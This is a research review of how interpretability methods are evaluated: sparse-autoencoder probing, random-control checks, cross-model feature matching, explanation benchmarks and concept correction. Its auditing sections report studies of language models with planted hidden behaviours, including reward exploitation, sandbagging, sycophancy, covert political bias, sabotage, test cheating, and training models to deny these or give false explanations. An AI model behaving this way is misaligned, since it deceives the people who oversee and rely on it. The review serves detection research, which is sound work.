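Linear probes can fail when concepts appear in new combinations. Suppose a network stores three on-or-off concepts in two activations, where concept A adds (1, 0), B adds (0, 1) and C adds (0.7, 0.7). A probe trained only on examples with one concept at a time can detect C by checking whether the activations sum to more than 1.2. But A and B together give (1, 1), so the probe wrongly detects C. No other straight dividing line works for every combination, because (1, 1) lies directly between two points where C is present: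 (0.7, 0.7) for C alone and (1.7, 1.7) for all three concepts.

Someone who knows what each concept adds can still solve the problem, because only A and B together give exactly (1, 1). Sparse coding similarly searches for a small set of concepts that explains each activation vector, while an SAE's encoder computes all the features in one step. In experiments where the researchers knew the true concepts, sparse coding recovered them and SAEs did not. The researchers suggest this failure is one reason for the poor results Kantamneni's team found. If they are right, the ordinary probe's advantage may not extend to new combinations of concepts.

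### Is a known concept the wrong test?

All of these tests begin with a concept that a person has chosen. Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that SAEs are better suited to discovery, where the concept is the output of the task rather than an input, as it is in probing. For example, an auditor might want to know which unexpected properties of a text bias a model. They accept that SAEs may be worse for known concepts, but say this shouldn't discourage people from using them to find unknown ones.

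The teams that reported the negative results had also found SAEs useful for discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues examined a dataset of texts written by people and by ChatGPT, and found that one of the most predictive features responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human texts in a space. Another feature responded to ungrammatical sentences and often conflicted with the labels of a well-known grammar dataset. The researchers had three language models vote on 1,000 of its sentences, and the majority vote differed from 25% of the labels. On those sentences, the single feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression.

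But ordinary probes could also have led to these discoveries. The team ran the logistic regression for AI text over millions of tokens and found that it too responded most strongly to punctuation. In a post about the paper, Kantamneni and Engels write that the SAE made such problems much easier to find in practice, partly because online tools for browsing features already existed. An SAE can also list several patterns separately, whereas an ordinary probe combines them into one score, which may hide the second or third most important.

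Neel Nanda, a senior author on both studies, replied to the discovery argument in an exchange copied below the DeepMind post. He agreed that finding unknown concepts is promising, but called it a weaker claim than the original one. Researchers had hoped that SAEs would break activations down completely into clear concepts, and he thought such a breakdown should have worked better for probing.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, disagreed because he thinks even a perfect SAE might not give better probes. He says the experiments test the hypothesis that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which could be false for reasons unrelated to SAEs. He would prefer a test in which people read the feature descriptions and decide which features a classifier may use. People could then remove a known shortcut even without labelled data that isolates it.

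Nanda answered that he would have been satisfied if SAE probes had been slightly worse than ordinary ones, but that a large gap suggests the SAE missed the right concept. That inference is reasonable if the model has a concept of harmful intent that matches the benchmark's. A commenter on the post pointed out that the model might use a slightly different concept. An SAE could describe that concept faithfully and still score lower than a probe trained on the benchmark's labels, because the probe would learn the benchmark's version. The commenter suggested predicting the model's own behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request.

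The negative results are therefore good evidence for trying an ordinary probe first to detect a known concept, but weaker evidence about whether SAE features describe the model correctly.

### Freezing parts of the SAE at random values

To see how much of an SAE's score depends on what it learned, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs normally and then trained versions in which one part stayed at or near its random starting values. There were three of these random controls:

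- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder vectors, which rebuild the activations, keep their random values, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder vectors keep their random values, so chance largely determines which inputs activate each feature. The SAE still learns the activation thresholds and the decoder vectors.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the decoder vectors can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

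The team used one layer of Llama-3-8B and two layers of Gemma-2-2B, and trained every SAE on 500 million tokens. They compared the SAEs on four measures.

Explained variance measures how well the autoencoder reconstructs its input. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. The probing test uses the one or five features that best separate the examples of a concept, and guessing would score 0.5.

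In the causal editing test, the researchers take a sentence such as "Paris is in France" and replace some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit changes the model's output for the country Paris is in to Japan but leaves its output for the language spoken there as French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

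For the interpretability score, one language model describes a feature, and another uses the description to predict which of 100 texts activate the feature. Half of the texts do, so random guessing also gives a score of 0.5.

The table shows results for one type of SAE at the earlier Gemma layer. Except for interpretability, the figures are averages over three seeds.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing | Interpretability |
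|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 | not stated |
| frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 | about 30% of features above 0.7 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the controls match fully trained SAEs, but no single control matches them on every measure. Their main comparison uses the best control for each measure, with the frozen decoder for probing and the soft-frozen decoder for editing and interpretability.

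The trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one feature and 20 of 30 for causal editing, so "match" understates how often they did better. The other comparisons may have missed real differences because each version had only three seeds.

### How random are the controls?

The soft-frozen decoder, which comes closest to the trained SAE overall, is the least random of the three. Each of its vectors must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value, which allows it to turn by up to 37 degrees. A vector that turns this far can have a similarity of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to its starting value. Two random directions in this layer's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so a soft-frozen vector can learn a great deal.

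Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any vector starting within the allowed distance of a particular true feature is less than 10⁻³¹⁵. That shows the vectors can't reach the feature exactly, but training could still turn them partly towards it. A stricter limit of 0.95 is more informative because it reduces the possible similarity with a new direction to about 0.31. With that limit, the scores fell only a little further, to 0.64 for probing with one feature and 0.68 for causal editing.

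The frozen-decoder control still has a trained encoder, and the probing test uses the encoder's activations. The frozen encoder is therefore the stricter control for probing and interpretability, and its scores are clearly lower. Even so, about 30% of features with random encoder vectors scored above 0.7 for interpretability. One feature, from either the soft-frozen or the frozen-encoder control, was described as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

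Chance explains some of this, because each Gemma SAE has 73,728 features, so some will line up with almost any concept, and the probing test uses labels to pick the best ones. In the interpretability test, half of the texts activate the feature, so accuracy is the same as balanced accuracy, which often failed to penalise labels that were too broad in tests by Oikarinen and colleagues.

### What the controls imply for benchmarks

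An SAE's benchmark score means little without the score of a random control. In the table, probing accuracy with one feature is 22 points above guessing for the trained SAE and 19 points above for a version with random decoder vectors. Only the three-point difference is evidence that training found better features. With five features, the trained SAE is 35 points above guessing and the control is 30 points above.

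The causal editing scores need even more care because an edit that changes nothing can still average 0.5. It leaves every other fact intact, so it can score 0 on one part and 1 on the other. At the later Gemma layer and in Llama, all the scores, including those of the trained SAEs, were between 0.48 and 0.54. One control in Llama scored 0.485 for editing even though it failed completely on explained variance (0) and probing accuracy (0.5). Only the earlier Gemma layer gives a useful comparison, and there the frozen decoder and frozen encoder scored well below the trained SAE.

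Good reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE has found the right features either. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and gave four types of SAE the correct number of features and level of activity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while one of the other types found three of the 3,200.

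The researchers recommend training all three controls alongside any new SAE, on the same data, and reporting the gap for each measure separately. They present their results as a criticism of the benchmarks, not of SAEs in general. Their tests on real activations didn't involve shifted data. Adding the same controls to a shift test would show whether learned features at least generalise better than random ones.

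### The same feature in another model

Comparing models instead of datasets raises similar questions. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two goals that earlier work often treated as one. Suppose two models process the same picture, producing activations x₁ and x₂, and each model has its own SAE with an encoder E and a decoder D.

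- Translation means that D₂(E₁(x₁)) ≈ x₂. The first model's features are enough to rebuild the second model's activations.
- Concept consistency means that E₁(x₁) ≈ E₂(x₂). Feature 12 in one SAE corresponds to feature 12 in the other.

In theory, the features match if and only if translation works perfectly, provided that both SAEs reconstruct their activations perfectly and no two sets of feature values decode to the same activations. But SAEs have more features than activation dimensions, so different feature values can decode to the same activations. For example, the second decoder might have the same "wings" vector at positions 12 and 30. If the first SAE uses feature 12 for wings and the second uses feature 30, translation works perfectly even though the features don't match.

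The researchers tested this with three image models. In one test in their benchmark, InterVenchA, a probe learns weights on one model's features and then applies the same weights to the other model's features. The translation score combines tests of this kind with measures of reconstruction, while the consistency score uses only the features. Each row below describes a method that adds a different goal to ordinary SAE training.

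| Additional training goal | Translation score | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| translation | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| consistency | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| both | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| both, with 1% of pictures paired | 0.73 | 0.80 |

Training for translation produced only a little consistency, and training for consistency didn't improve translation. So being able to predict one model's activations from another model's features doesn't show that the two models share concepts.

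In the last row, the SAEs were trained with paired activations for only 1% of the pictures. For the rest, training made the overall distributions similar without specifying which activations belonged together. Matching the distributions without any pairs gave a consistency score of 0. This fits the earlier warning by Zhao and colleagues that two domains can have similar overall distributions while their classes are mixed up.

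The benchmark also showed that the crosscoder's consistency score came from its design. A crosscoder, a type of SAE, sums the outputs of several models' encoders into one shared set of features. The score was 0.79 with the shared features but 0 when each encoder worked alone.

### Checking the score against human judgement

Dhimoila and colleagues then checked whether people agreed with the benchmark. Eight volunteers, recruited from colleagues and relatives, completed 2,063 trials. In each trial, they saw the pictures that most strongly activated a feature in one model, then two sets of pictures for features in another model, one for the supposedly matching feature and one for a random feature. The volunteers chose the set that looked more similar to the first pictures.

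| Features | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| SAEs trained without any alignment | 51.7% |
| aligned SAEs, low benchmark score | 58.6% |
| aligned SAEs, high benchmark score | 66.5% |

Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The odds of a correct choice were 1.5 times as high for high-scoring features as for low-scoring ones (95% interval 1.24 to 1.81), so the benchmark measures something that people can see.

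The agreement is modest, however. Volunteers chose the wrong set in a third of the trials where the benchmark indicated a good match. The study also compared only extremes. It counted a feature as well matched if a probe's accuracy after transfer to the other model was above 90%, and as badly matched if it was below 20%. The results therefore don't show whether people would notice the smaller differences that usually separate competing methods.

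## Do high-scoring explanations help people?

People can prefer an explanation that doesn't help them do anything better. Researchers measure preference by asking people, or AI models in their place, to compare explanations. They measure usefulness by setting a task, such as correcting a model's mistakes or finding out what is wrong with it. In recent studies, people often disagreed about which explanation was better, and explanations helped with some tasks much more than others.

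### Which explanation do people prefer?

Concept overlap can't compare models that use different vocabularies. If one model explains "crow" with "black wings" and another with "dark feathers", their overlap is 0, although the explanations are nearly the same. Many newer concept bottleneck models use automatically generated concept lists, so their vocabularies rarely match.

In *CBX-Bench*, Karadag, Oklan and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare explanations from different models. Raters saw a picture, its correct class, and the predictions of two of three models (LF-CBM, VLG-CBM and the newer CBM-Suite). Each prediction came with the five concepts that contributed most to it and their relative weights. Raters chose the more useful explanation or marked the two as equally good or equally bad. Three people judged each of the 900 comparisons.

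If we count both kinds of tie as one answer, all three raters agreed on only 31% of the comparisons, two agreed on 56%, and all three differed on 12%. Raters choosing at random among the three answers would all have agreed 11% of the time and all differed 22% of the time. So people do share some standard for a good explanation, but a single rater's verdict on a single picture is unreliable.

### AI judges

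To avoid paying raters for every new model, Karadag and colleagues built a panel of five small AI models that can read pictures and text. Each judge scores an explanation from 1 to 9, and the benchmark rescales the sum to run from 0 to 1:

score = (sum of the five scores − 5) / 40

When people preferred one explanation in a pair, the panel agreed with them 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% for a random ranking. When the raters were unanimous, the panel agreed 83.3% of the time.

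The panel's advantage over a single judge is less clear. The best single judge recovered 63.3% of the preferences, but giving both explanations the same score counts as wrong, and a sum of five scores should tie less often. When the test included comparisons that people had called a tie, the panel recovered 56.9% and the best single judge 57.5%, with chance at 35%. The researchers also chose the panel from 21 scoring methods using the same human judgements, so the panel's 70.7% may be slightly too high.

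AI judges did poorly when asked directly which of two explanations was better. Swapping the order of the explanations changed the judge's answer in 17% to 33% of comparisons, depending on the judge.

The panel's ranking was very different from a ranking by accuracy:

| Model | Birds, panel score | Birds, accuracy | Objects, panel score | Objects, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaBM | 0.71 | 76.9% | 0.74 | 75.1% |
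| VLG-CBM | 0.59 | 75.8% | 0.55 | 73.2% |
| CBM-Suite | 0.49 | 86.7% | 0.55 | 81.6% |
| LF-CBM | 0.49 | 74.3% | 0.50 | 72.0% |
| V2C-CBM | 0.31 | 83.0% | 0.37 | 84.1% |

V2C-CBM was the most accurate model on objects but had the lowest panel score. CaBM's first place calls for some caution, because CaBM wasn't in the human study and three of its four authors also worked on the benchmark. CaBM also draws its concepts from free-form captions, a style that AI judges might rate higher than people do.

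How well an AI judge agrees with people also depends on what it is judging. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) had four AI models classify pictures and explain their answers. Another model scored the explanations on nine qualities, and three researchers scored a sample of 192. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The last column compares two AI judges with each other.

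| Quality | AI judge and people | Two AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| mentions the main things in the picture | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| easy to understand | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| follows the instructions | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| separates the class from the alternatives | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| logically coherent | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| specific | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| concise | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| makes no claim the picture contradicts | 0.38 | 0.34 |
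| counts things correctly | 0.23 | 0.17 |

Agreement was lowest on the two qualities that most directly concern factual errors. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues point out that nearly all explanations scored close to 5 out of 5 for avoiding false claims, so there was little to rank, and that people also found the counting hard to score. These points reasonably account for the low agreement, but they don't make the judge's scores any more useful for catching false statements.

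### Why preference measures plausibility

A judge who sees a picture, a label and five concepts can tell whether the concepts are visible and make sense as reasons for the label, but not whether the model used them. Even for the network that learned to recognize alarm clocks from catalogue photos, most judges would prefer "round face, bells on top" to "white background".

The instructions for the AI panel list "concept faithfulness" as a criterion but define it as whether the weights reflect plausible importance. Karadag and colleagues warn against reading a top rank as proof that an explanation is fully faithful.

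Showing only five concepts adds to the problem. Srivastava and colleagues found with a deletion test that the top five often don't account for the decision, and a rater can't tell when they don't.

### Correcting a model when the rule is known

*Measuring What Matters* introduces two artificial tasks in which the researchers wrote the rule that maps concepts to labels. This gives each task a right answer that doesn't depend on taste, and it lets the researchers trace failures to their causes.

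In the first task, a model sorts cartoon robots into "Glorps" and "Drents" by body parts such as head shape, feet and knees. A user can see the parts but doesn't know the rule. The model predicts the parts, the user corrects some of them, and the model then predicts the type again. The benefit is:

gain = accuracy of the concept model after corrections − accuracy of a black-box model

The black box was 88% accurate. The table shows an ordinary concept bottleneck model that had all the right concepts. The corrections were simulated, so no people took part.

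| Who corrects the concepts | No corrections | Up to one per robot | All uncertain concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| someone who is always right | 84.5% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| someone who is right 80% of the time | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.0% |
| a language model | 84.5% | 83.9% | 83.6% |

Perfect corrections improved the model by about four points, nearly all of it from the first correction. With a more realistic expert, the model only matched the black box after one correction, and further corrections made it worse, probably because the expert replaced right values with wrong ones.

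The language model was also right about 80% of the time overall, but its answers about knees were no better than guesses. The concept model couldn't detect knees either, so correct answers about them would have helped most. A corrector's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how useful its corrections will be.

The other main failures came from the concepts and the way the researchers trained the model:

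- **A missing concept.** In another version, the concept list covered only the six foot shapes in the training sample, and 40% of the test robots had one of four others. With every listed concept corrected, the model was right on 77% of those robots and 92% of the rest, and overall it stayed about two points below the black box. Three more elaborate designs that pass on extra information from the picture didn't beat the black box either.
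- **Automatic concept labels.** When an AI model labelled the training concepts, replacing every uncertain prediction with the training label cut accuracy from 72% to 54%. The model had relied on leakage, which the corrections erased.
- **A reasonable-looking constraint.** The researchers stopped the model from using knees as evidence, as a practitioner might if the detector can't see them. Accuracy before corrections rose, but the benefit of correcting every concept fell from about eight points to one or two. Someone who chose between the two models by their uncorrected accuracy would pick the one that people can help less.

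### Saving a person's work

The second task is to check completed Sudoku boards with handwritten entries. Each of the 27 concepts is whether a particular row, column or block contains every digit from 1 to 9 exactly once, and a board is valid only if all 27 hold. The model decides only the boards on which it can meet a target of 99% accuracy. It passes the others to a person, who can check a few concepts instead of the whole board.

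work saved = share of boards the model decides − average share of concepts a person checks

On clear pictures, the ordinary bottleneck model decided 79.8% of boards without help. With up to three checks per deferred board, it decided 84.0%, and the checks took 2.1% of the work, leaving a net saving of 81.9%. Checking every concept on the deferred boards let it decide 88.5%, but the checks took 14.0% of the work and the net saving fell to 74.5%. These differences are small compared with the variation between training runs, but they show how extra checking can take more work than it saves.

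A black box saved only 2.6%. That comparison favours the concept models because they had 27 extra labels for every training board. A fairer test would give the black box the same labels, as in the matched comparisons for transfer accuracy.

On blurry pictures, the bottleneck model decided only 58.8% of boards without help, even though each concept detector was a few points less accurate. Small errors add up over 27 concepts. If each detector is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, 24% of boards contain at least one error. If each is right 97% of the time, 56% do.

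### Searching for a planted behaviour

To correct concepts, someone must already know what to look for. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. Because the first group planted the behaviour, the auditors' findings can be scored against a known answer.

In the best-known auditing game, from a 2025 paper by Sam Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams found that a language model had a hidden goal of exploiting flaws in its reward system. Games with human auditors are hard to repeat, because auditors who know the answer can't play again. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which studied models that deliberately do badly on tests, had one team of auditors and ten models. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) looked promising, but the researchers tried them only after learning which models were sandbagging,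 so this is weak evidence that they would have helped during the game.

AI agents can play the game by Marks and colleagues as often as researchers like. In Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent solved it in 13% of runs, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were both key to winning. Anthropic also used this game to develop the agent, so the rates may not carry over to other models.

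In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison with 56 models and 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. The auditor was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

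| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| none, only chat | 35.5% |
| having the model continue plain text, with a helper AI writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| choosing the first words of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| any of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| records of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
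| changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The last row covers one of the study's five interpretability tools. The five tools raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. They lowered it by about four percentage points on models with stronger training against confessing. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

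SAEs helped in individual cases. The agent discovered that one model was sceptical of AI regulation in one of 16 runs without an SAE and in eight of 16 with one. This was because features about AI governance prompted it to ask the right questions. But on a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE showed features about the format of programming problems, and the agent still asked only general coding questions. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap and suggest that it may narrow as agents become more capable.

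### Tool, auditor or access?

A successful audit doesn't by itself show that the interpretability tool was responsible. In AuditBench, agents with and without a helper could prompt the model in the same three ways, but only those with a helper did better than plain chat, because the helper used many varied prompts. In Anthropic's game, pooling tripled the success rate with the same tools, so the improvement came from how the auditors worked. The search tool depends on access to the training data, which an outside auditor may not have.

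Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that a human working with an AI agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and didn't flag two harmless ones. This is encouraging for the whole procedure, but the saboteurs weren't trained to hide what they were doing, and the result doesn't separate the human's contribution from the agent's.

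In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a test that separates what a tool adds from what the auditor could learn by asking the model. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule based on one to four of ten listed facts. Some models learned to explain their true rule, some to give a false explanation citing other facts, and some to give no explanation. An AI auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict the rest. The table shows the auditor's accuracy in percent.

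| What the auditor had besides the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| the model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Gradients and relevance patching were the only interpretability tools that reliably helped. Gradients measure how strongly the output responds to small changes in each fact, and relevance patching refines this measure. When the model explained itself truthfully, asking it worked at least as well as any of the tools.

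False explanations lowered accuracy by about two points compared with no explanation, which is within the margin of error. There is clearer evidence that they misled the auditor, which named facts from the false explanation 21.8% of the time, compared with 15.2% expected by chance.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what a tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √( ½ I(Y; W | D, V, X) )

Here Y is the model's decision on a new input X, W is the tool's output, D is the set of example decisions, and V is the model's own explanation. I is the information, in nats, that W adds about Y once the auditor knows X, D and V (1 bit is about 0.69 nats). If the tool adds 0.01 bits, even an ideal auditor gains at most about six points. If the tool only repeats the model's own explanation, the auditor gains nothing.

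The auditor's assumptions matter too. A simple program that tried decision trees consistent with the ten examples scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three columns, about the same as the auditor with gradients. The program had no access to the model's internals, but it knew what form the hidden rule took.

### Planted and natural behaviours

Success also depends on how the behaviour got into the model. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in military contexts, in several ways and matched how often each version of a quirk appeared. One tool they tested was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. With it, an AI investigator identified the quirk 41% of the time in models trained on it directly, but only 16% of the time in models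 trained to imitate those models' answers. SAEs gave so little usable signal that the team left them out of the main results.

Benchmarks could therefore overstate how well tools work if they use behaviours that are unusually easy to read from activations. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that measures of a planted behaviour's realism correlate with how easily auditors find it, but it doesn't show that realism causes the difference.

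In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. In one example, a model misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30. They collected many such experiments and asked an AI agent to predict whether a given edit would change the model's behaviour.

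Activation oracles, SAE features and written descriptions of activations had all helped in earlier audits of planted behaviours. Here, none improved the agent's predictions, and the result was the same with agents from three companies. The tools usually detected both the prompt feature and the behaviour, but their output rarely connected the two. The cause was explicit in the written descriptions for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

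The agent in this test already had the conversation and a suggested cause, while an auditor first has to come up with the suspicion. The tools might still help with that, as the SAE did for the model that was sceptical of AI regulation.

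## Can interpretability claims be tested at all?

Auditors can score their findings in a game with a planted behaviour because the people who planted it know the answer. Ordinary models have no such known answer, and critics have argued that nobody can really test interpretability claims about them. Some say the word "interpretability" has no definite meaning. Others point to experiments in which many explanations fitted the same network, or in which a method found an explanation in a network that had never learned anything. These objections defeat some claims, but a specific claim such as "this concept detects round faces" can survive them if researchers state it so that a result could refute it.

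### Does "interpretability" name one property?

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, noticed that researchers often called a model interpretable without defining the term. He reasoned that either everyone agreed on an unwritten definition, or the term was ill-defined and the claims only looked scientific. He concluded that it was ill-defined because researchers wanted interpretability for such different reasons. Some wanted users to trust a model, some hoped to discover causes in the data, and some wanted to check that decisions were fair.

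The papers also use "interpretable" for different properties. It can mean that a model is simple enough for a person to work through the whole calculation, that each of its parts has a clear meaning, or that its training always reaches the same solution. A model can have one of these properties without the others. People often call linear models more interpretable than deep networks, and training a linear model does reach a unique solution, but nobody can take in thousands of weights at once, and single weights can mislead. Lipton notes that the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model's inputs also include whether a person is old, very young or has a weak immune system.

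Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, adds that without an adequate account of interpretability, nobody can judge whether a technical feature captures it. Krishnan also thinks that people usually want interpretability as a means to another goal, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, and that there may be other ways to achieve that goal. For example, a bank worried about discrimination could compare its model's decisions on matched pairs of applicants without explaining any of the decisions.

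The objection applies to any single score for "interpretability". If one model has higher same-class overlap and another has higher transfer accuracy, neither is more interpretable until someone specifies what the explanations are for. But the objection doesn't apply to the claim that a concept detects round faces, because that claim doesn't depend on what "interpretability" means. Lipton himself recommends that authors choose a specific definition and show that their model or method meets it.

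Later writers have followed that advice. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, distinguishes types of interpretability by which parts of machine learning someone wants to explain and which parts they use to explain them. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) goes further and treats interpretability as a formal property once the premises are fixed. It describes three ways to refute a claim. A mathematical check can refute the claim that a model has a certain symmetry, a benchmark can refute the claim that models with a certain constraint cannot solve a task, and a user study can refute the claim that people can predict a model's behaviour on new inputs.

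This makes the claims testable, but someone still has to choose the premises. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) discuss a closely related definition based on symmetries. They object that the definition leaves out how breaking a symmetry leads to a practical failure, and that preferring structure that people find easy to read could hide structure that affects the model's behaviour.

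### Claims that a result could refute

A claim is falsifiable if some possible result would count against it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that the field has relied too much on pictures and intuition instead of falsifiable claims. Their first example is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered to a network. Other researchers had given networks random weights, or trained them on shuffled labels, and found that many saliency methods still produced nearly the same maps. The maps often resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which doesn't use a network, and they looked right because people notice edges too.

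Leavitt and Morcos's second example is the neuron that responds mainly to one class, which looks important and makes a good picture. They had earlier trained networks with a penalty on this selectivity, and found that the networks largely didn't need it and could even perform better with less of it.

They show how to improve a claim in stages. "Selective neurons are the foundation of network function" is so vague that no result could contradict it. "If selectivity matters, we should find selective neurons" is falsifiable, but some selective neurons might exist by chance or serve no purpose. "If selective neurons are necessary for the best accuracy, removing them will lower accuracy" predicts the result of an experiment. In the strongest version, they name a feature, such as curves, and predict that removing a curve neuron will hurt accuracy on pictures with curves, in proportion to how selective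 the neuron is. They also give a rival hypothesis, that the network spreads information about curves over many neurons, in which case removing the shared direction should do more damage than removing single neurons.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, say a claim should also be reproducible, which for them includes holding on inputs unlike the training data, and should predict what the model will do in new situations. In their example, a model translates "the doctor" into Spanish and has to choose a gender. In its training data, every doctor is a man, and every man is a doctor. One neuron makes the model choose the masculine form. "Doctor" and "male" describe this neuron equally well, but only "doctor" would mean that the model infers gender from profession. Sentences about female doctors or male nurses, which are missing from the training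 data, would show which description is right.

Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against their standards, and none meets all three:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| sparse autoencoders | maybe | no | maybe |
| concept bottleneck models | yes | maybe | no |
| attention maps | no | no | no |
| probes | maybe | yes | maybe |

These ratings are the researchers' judgement, and they are hard to apply because falsifiability is a property of claims more than of methods. The label "living rooms" on a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature was falsifiable, and French text refuted it. Bottleneck models are rated "yes", but several experiments on leakage have refuted the claim that such a model's output depends only on its named concepts. The checklist that Moshkovitz and colleagues propose for papers is a better approach because it applies the test of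 falsifiability to each paper's claims.

### Many explanations for one network

Competing claims can all be falsifiable and still pass the same test. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data, together with the assumptions, allow only one value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense. They used networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation.

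Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps, including "A or B, and not both" and "A and not B, or B and not A". The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, and the researchers used two approaches to look for how it computed XOR.

The first way starts by finding a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right answers when everything else is removed. The researchers then looked for a logical step that matched the activations of each neuron in the circuit. They found 85 circuits that made no mistakes, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or more than 45,000 explanations in total.

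The second way is to start from an algorithm and look for places in the network that could hold its intermediate results. Researchers test each place by changing the activations there and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The team tried only two algorithms. Both passed perfectly, and the team found 159 ways to fit them to the network.

Larger networks had more explanations. Among networks with at least one circuit reading, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. No network had exactly one. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number but didn't bring it down to one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

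The totals make the disagreement look somewhat larger than it is, because two explanations count as different even if they place the same algorithm in slightly different neurons. But the two algorithms for XOR describe different computations, and choosing the simplest explanation didn't resolve the disagreement either. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that toy networks may not represent large language models, though they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

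The tests may be too lenient. A circuit passes if it gives the right outputs, whether or not the full network relies on it. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria that would require an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. They also consider dropping the requirement that an explanation be unique. Classical mechanics, for example, has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

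### Two accounts of one mechanism

A question can have an answer even when published explanations conflict. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave conflicting accounts of the same mechanism. A third paper, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024), found that each account was partly correct.

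The networks in all three papers learned to combine reorderings of five objects, which can be reordered in 120 ways. The network receives two reorderings and must output the one that has the same effect as doing both. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) concluded that the network represents reorderings as matrices and multiplies them. Stander and colleagues (2024) concluded that its neurons work with families of reorderings, such as all those that move object 2 to place 4. If the combined reordering isn't in a neuron's family, the neuron raises the scores of answers outside that family.

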